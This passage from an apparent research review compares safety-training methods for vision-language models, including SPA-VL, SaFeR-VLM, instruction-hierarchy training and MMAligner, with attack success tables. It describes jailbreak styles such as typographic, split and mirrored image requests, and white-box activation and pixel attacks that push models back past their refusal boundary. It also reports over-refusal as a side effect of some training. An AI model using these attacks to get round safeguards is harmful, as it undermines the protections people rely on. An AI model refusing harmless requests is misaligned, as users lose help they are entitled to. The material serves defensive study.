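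VLGuard training did much better, cutting FigStep's attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B to 0. But VLGuard has ten times as many images, and they are more varied, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, separated the effect of variety from that of quantity, but they varied the questions and answers rather than the attack style. Their dataset has about 93,000 training examples. Gemini wrote an easy question, a harder question and a provocative statement for each image, and 12 models supplied the answers. GPT-4V then compared two answers at a time and chose the less harmful one, or the more helpful one if they were equally harmless. The researchers discarded images with more than five words on them, so the training data included almost no typographic images.

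They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on several subsets of about 10,000 examples. The table gives attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench and on typed harmful requests that also told the model to begin by agreeing:

| Training subset | Typographic images | MM-SafetyBench average | Typed, told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 22.6% | 20.5% | 99.8% |
| Easy questions only | 2.4% | 3.7% | 24.0% |
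| Hard questions only | 3.6% | 3.9% | 11.5% |
| Statements only | 4.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Answers from the three safest models | 10.7% | 9.7% | 65.4% |
| Answers from the five least safe models | 8.9% | 6.7% | 60.8% |
| All question types, all 12 models | 2.4% | 2.5% | 6.5% |

Mixing question types made little difference to the image attacks, where the mixed subset's lead is within sampling error. Mixing answers mattered more, cutting the MM-SafetyBench average from 9.7% when the answers came only from the safest models to 2.5% when they came from all 12. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see both good and bad answers to learn what to avoid. If so, seeing both kinds helped protect the model against a visual style that the training images hardly contained.

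A researcher could use the same method to measure the value of mixing attack styles by training one model on 10,000 photographs and another on 10,000 examples split between photographs, typographic images and harmful combinations.

### Building the data automatically

Compositional examples are slow to write by hand. Qu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios*, automated the work with Gemini 1.5 Flash, starting from ordinary photographs instead of a list of harms. The model looked for a hidden danger in each picture, such as the flammable paper in a bookshop, and then wrote a harmless-sounding text that would make the danger real, such as one about heating.

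The researchers ran this process on 10,000 COCO photographs and found 39 kinds of risk. They then searched a much larger image collection for more pictures of each kind, and used another model to remove images and texts that were unsafe by themselves. This produced 35,610 pairs. They checked 500 by hand and found no faulty ones.

Qu and colleagues used the pairs to train a model that judges whether answers are safe, rather than an assistant that has to respond safely. The judge became more accurate on other safety datasets as the researchers raised the number of risk types from 5 to 20. An assistant might not benefit as much, because judging an answer is easier than noticing the danger unprompted. On 500 test pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly labelled 92% of the unsafe answers but gave a safe answer itself only 22% of the time.

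Every pair in the dataset is also dangerous. An assistant trained on these pairs alone could learn to warn about any photograph, so a developer would need to add harmless texts for the same photographs.

### Learning from rejected answers

SPA-VL pairs each chosen answer $y_w$ with a rejected answer $y_l$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

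Here $x$ is the image and request together, $\pi_\theta$ is the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. At the start of training, both logarithms inside the brackets are zero, so the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, the loss falls to 0.49 once the chosen answer is ten times as likely as before and the rejected one is a tenth as likely.

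Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes two steps. The researchers first trained a reward model $r$ to score chosen answers above rejected ones, using the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. LLaVA then wrote its own answers, and training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. PPO scores answers the model writes during training, so it can correct mistakes that don't appear in the stored pairs.

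The next table shows how the results changed with the number of examples. Helpfulness is the share of comparisons in which LLaVA's answer beat GPT-4V's, counting only cases where both answers were safe.

| Examples | Typographic attack success, DPO | Typographic attack success, PPO | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.2% | 18.5% | 24% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 17.9% | 19.1% | 36% | 29% |
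| 5,000 | 4.2% | 13.1% | 43% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 6.0% | 41% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 0% | 46% | 52% |
| 90,000 | 1.2% | 0% | 51% | 71% |

The protection levelled off at about 30,000 examples. Because each run made only one pass through its examples, a larger dataset also meant longer training. Zong and colleagues made three passes through VLGuard, so this result doesn't mean that preference training needs ten times as much data as VLGuard.

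After DPO on SPA-VL, the success rate of typographic attacks also fell in other models, from 23.2% to 1.2% on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 26.2% to 0.6% on InternLM-XComposer. This is fairly good evidence of protection against an unseen visual form, although MM-SafetyBench's typographic images contain short phrases, some of which could have passed the five-word filter.

Preference training on all 90,000 examples reduced some of LLaVA's general abilities. Its score on a test of reading text in pictures fell from 46.1 to 43.6 with DPO and 44.6 with PPO. Its score on a test of whether it invents objects fell from 85.9 to 80.3 with DPO and 82.1 with PPO. Its scores on two broader benchmarks changed by less than a point.

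The bigger drawback may be over-refusal. The helpfulness comparison doesn't measure it directly, but Chen and colleagues found it after reinforcement learning on SPA-VL. Training on SPA-VL also protected models well when a harmful phrase was visible, but much less on VLSBench, where the model has to infer the danger from the picture.

### Rewarding the reasoning

MIRage taught models to explain danger by giving them written explanations to copy. *SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead had the model write its own reasoning and rewarded good reasoning.

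The researchers began with about 159,000 examples from SPA-VL and two other datasets and had seven models answer each one three times. They kept 10,000 examples whose answers were of middling quality and varied a lot, so that the model being trained could learn something from each.

During training, Qwen2.5-VL writes five attempts at each example, and a separate reward model checks whether each is safe. If an attempt is unsafe, Qwen has to explain what was wrong and write a corrected answer. The reward model then scores the reasoning $r$ and the answer $a$, with penalties for contradictions and for describing things that aren't in the picture. Each attempt's total reward is

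$$R = r + a + \lambda f$$

where $f$ checks the format and $\lambda$ is its weight. Training compares each reward with the others for the same example:

$$A = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. If the rewards were 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4, for example, the best attempt would get an advantage of about 1.2 and the worst about −1.5. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

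When Qwen corrects an unsafe attempt, only the explanation and the correction count towards learning, so training never directly lowers the probability of the unsafe attempt. Any improvement in first answers has to carry over from practice at correcting unsafe ones and from the attempts that were safe to begin with.

Four of the six benchmarks in the study supplied no training examples. GPT-4o mini scored the reasoning and the final answer separately. The safety figures below are the share of responses that received the highest safety score, averaged over the two parts. The helpfulness figures are the share that received one of the top two helpfulness scores.

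| Outside benchmark | Safety, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Safety, SaFeR-VLM-7B | Helpfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 57% | 93% | 76% → 85% |
| VLGuard | 75% | 94% | 85% → 96% |
| SIUO | 36% | 63% | 61% → 70% |
| MSSBench | 10% | 57% | 46% → 67% |

The gains on SIUO and MSSBench are the most interesting because both benchmarks test compositional harm. On MSSBench, the 7-billion-parameter model also scored higher than GPT-5 mini, which reached 40%. But the benchmarks may not test a style that was missing from training, since a pool of 159,000 examples could easily include some compositional ones.

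Training the 3-billion-parameter version with a reward for the answer alone raised its MSSBench safety score from 8% to 24%. Adding a reward for reasoning raised the score to 42%, and having the model correct its unsafe attempts raised it to 47%. Some of the gain from 24% to 42% may come from the metric, because half of the safety score depends on the reasoning that the second reward was designed to improve.

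It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from extra caution. A judge can rate a refusal as helpful because it suggests a safer alternative, so rising helpfulness scores don't rule out over-refusal. Separate results for MSSBench's safe and unsafe situations would show how well a model distinguishes the two, but the published table combines them.

### Training on conflicting instructions

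A model might resist more styles of attack if it learned a rule broader than refusal. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's system message outranks the user's request. Their training set contained no safety data. In a typical example, the system message requires exactly three paragraphs, and the user's request either fits this or conflicts with it. A simple program checks whether the answer follows the right instruction, so reinforcement learning needs no reward model.

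A second version of the dataset shows the user's request as plain text in an image, and a third takes half of its examples from each of the other two. All three have 7,192 examples, so the comparison separates the effect of the mix of text and images from the effect of dataset size.

They trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL Thinking and tested them on FigStep and two versions of MML. One MML attack splits the request between image and text, and the other also mirrors the text. GPT-5.4 mini gave these attack success rates:

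| Training | 4B: FigStep | 4B: split | 4B: mirrored | 8B: FigStep | 8B: split | 8B: mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no safety prompt | 28.0% | 29.0% | 11.2% | 4.2% | 13.2% | 24.3% |
| None | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Typed requests | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% | 0% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| Requests in images | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 19.3% |
| Half of each | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 0% | 4.4% | 15.3% |

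All rows except the first include a system message with safety rules. The mirrored columns count only cases where the model managed to read the text.

Training cut the success rate of split requests by more than half in both models. On the smaller model, training on text alone gave about 80% of the improvement that training on images alone did. Training on a mix of the two worked significantly better than text alone, but not significantly better than images alone. On the larger model, results from the three datasets did not differ significantly.

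Mirrored text was the main exception. The larger model complied with 10.6% of these requests when it had only the safety rules, and with 15% to 19% after training. Training also cut its failures to read mirrored text from 23% to between 3% and 5%, but that doesn't explain the higher compliance rate, which excludes those failures.

FigStep's visual form was not new to the models trained on images, since their training requests were also plain text on a blank background. The harmful topics were new, but the safety rules used in testing covered them. Those rules were unusually specific and required the model to refuse if the decoded meaning of a hidden instruction was harmful, which closely describes the MML attacks. So the training seems to have made the models better at applying someone else's rules rather than at recognising harm for themselves.

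Another control suggests that learning to resolve conflicts helped mainly against the harder attacks. Sansoterra and colleagues trained the smaller model only on image requests that agreed with the system message. FigStep's success rate still fell to 0, but the split attack worked 22.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% after training on the mixed set, which included conflicts.

The rates above also count only full compliance, a score of 5 on the judge's five-point scale. If we include scores of 4, which cover partial harmful help, the split attack on the larger model succeeded 53% of the time with the safety rules alone and 24% after mixed training. The judge also missed 12 of the 43 answers that humans considered unsafe.

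The side effects of training depended on the dataset. On a set of typed jailbreaks and harmless requests, the larger model completed 91% of the harmless requests with the safety rules alone, 87% after mixed training and 78% after text-only training. General knowledge scores fell from 81.5 to 79.1 after mixed training and to 76.0 after text-only training, but did not fall after image-only training. On real memes, the model answered 99% of harmless requests after mixed training, up from 97%.

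Mixed training also helped when a model acted as a web agent. It lowered the success rate of harmful tasks from 23% to 18%, and the model completed about as many harmless tasks as before.

### Moving harmful inputs across the refusal boundary

Zhang, Li and colleagues start from the idea that a model already has a working refusal mechanism but harmful images fail to trigger it. They tested 972 requests both as typed text and with an image. Qwen2.5-VL refused 82% of the harmful requests when they were typed and 50% when they came with an image. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 42% when they were typed and 0.6% when they came with an image.

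Like D'Incà and colleagues, they found a direction $d$ in the model's activations that separates refused typed requests from safe ones. They then shifted the activations for safe image inputs along $d$ until the model refused, and took the median distance as the refusal boundary $\tau$. As a check, they shifted the activations for 50 other safe inputs by the same distance. The model refused 68% to 92% of these inputs when the shift was along $d$, 0% to 8% when it was in the opposite direction, and 0% to 18% when it was in a perpendicular direction. This is good evidence that $d$ influences refusal even when the input includes an image.

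MMAligner trains the model to move harmful image inputs over the boundary. For an input with activation $e(x)$, its position relative to the boundary is

$$\delta(x) = \langle e(x)-\mu_{\text{safe}},\, d\rangle - \tau$$

where $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ is the average activation of safe image inputs. A positive value means that the input is on the refusal side. The loss for harmful inputs is

$$0.5\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\delta}\big) + 0.05\,\max(0,\delta)^2$$

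The loss is about 1.5 at $\delta=-3$, falls to 0.2 just past the boundary and rises to about 0.5 at $\delta=3$. The second term matters because pushing activations too far damages the model's answers. Training alternates between this loss and a separate one that keeps the activations of safe image inputs close to their original values. The unlearning method RMU instead moves the activations of harmful inputs towards a random point.

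All three methods in the next table used the same 200 examples. One of them tuned only the projection layer. The figures are refusal rates averaged over the four models:

| Training | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Templates | Persuasion | Average of the three jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 8% | 59% | 62% | 43.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67% | 11% | 66% | 81% | 52.7% |
| Projection layer only | 71% | 65% | 72% | 78% | 71.7% |
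| MMAligner | 99.8% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98.5% |

The jailbreak average gives about 13 persuasion prompts the same weight as roughly 177 templates. The perfect FigStep result is also uncertain, because with 22 refusals in 22 independent tries, the true failure rate could still be about 13%.

The judge's definition of refusal may have raised these rates as well, because it includes answers that only describe the image. In one printed example, LLaVA-1.6 described a picture of a security camera instead of refusing to help someone install hidden ones. That answer is safe, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful.

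MMAligner only slightly reduced the models' ordinary abilities. It lowered scores on two general benchmarks by 1% to 2% on average, and the models refused at most 3.3% of harmless image inputs.

The researchers also tested two attacks by someone with full access to the trained model. One changed the internal activations directly to push them back across the boundary and produced harmful answers in 0% to 30% of cases, depending on the model. The other optimised the image's pixels for the same purpose and succeeded in 0% to 5% of cases.

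The second result came from a weaker search than the one behind the 76% that *Adversary-Aware DPO* reports for refusal-tuned LLaVA-1.5, which may be part of why it looks better. The search took only ten steps, let each colour value change by only half the common limit of 16/255, and tried to reverse MMAligner's shift instead of directly making a harmful answer more likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the low success rate partly to the signal that guides the search fading on its way back through the network. If so, the search may have missed images that would work. They place pixel attacks aimed at the image encoder outside the method's scope, so adversarial training remains the more direct remedy for those.

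### Recognition, caution or a better base model?

Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained the four models on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, all answered with refusals. These models refused between 94% and 100% of each kind of jailbreak, about as many as with MMAligner, but they often refused ordinary requests too. (The researchers based this on the method of Wang, Guan and colleagues, who had also included 5,000 normal answers.)

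MMAligner's models kept answering harmless requests, so blanket refusal can't explain its results. Some of the harmless examples in the paper also have a phrase drawn at the bottom of the image, like the harmful ones, so a model that refused all drawn text would probably have done worse on them. But the method may not have taught the models to recognise any new kind of harm. Before training, when the models didn't refuse a harmful image request, 92% of their answers addressed it at least in part, so they had usually understood what the user wanted. MMAligner mostly seems to connect that understanding to refusals that the language model had learned from text. It would therefore help little with harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse when they are typed.

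SPA-VL and SaFeR-VLM have a better chance of teaching new judgements because their training uses the content of good and bad answers. SaFeR-VLM's gains on compositional harm are the best sign of this, but without refusal rates on matched harmless scenes, we can't tell how much of those gains comes from caution.

Better base models explain some of the low attack success rates, especially on FigStep. Before any added training, FigStep worked on 28% of prompts with the smaller Qwen3-VL and 4% with the larger one, and safety rules alone reduced the larger model's rate to 0. Developers of such models need harder tests to tell whether their training helps. But a model that resists one style well can still be weak against another. Before any added training, Llama 3.2 Vision refused 96% of the jailbreak templates but only one of about 22 FigStep prompts.

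The new refusals also differ in how much later training weakens them. Zhang, Li and colleagues took models trained in three ways and fine-tuned them again on 1,000 ordinary image conversations. Average refusal on MM-SafetyBench fell from 99.8% to 83% for MMAligner, from 67% to 44% for ordinary fine-tuning, and from 100% to 40% for the models that had learned to refuse everything.
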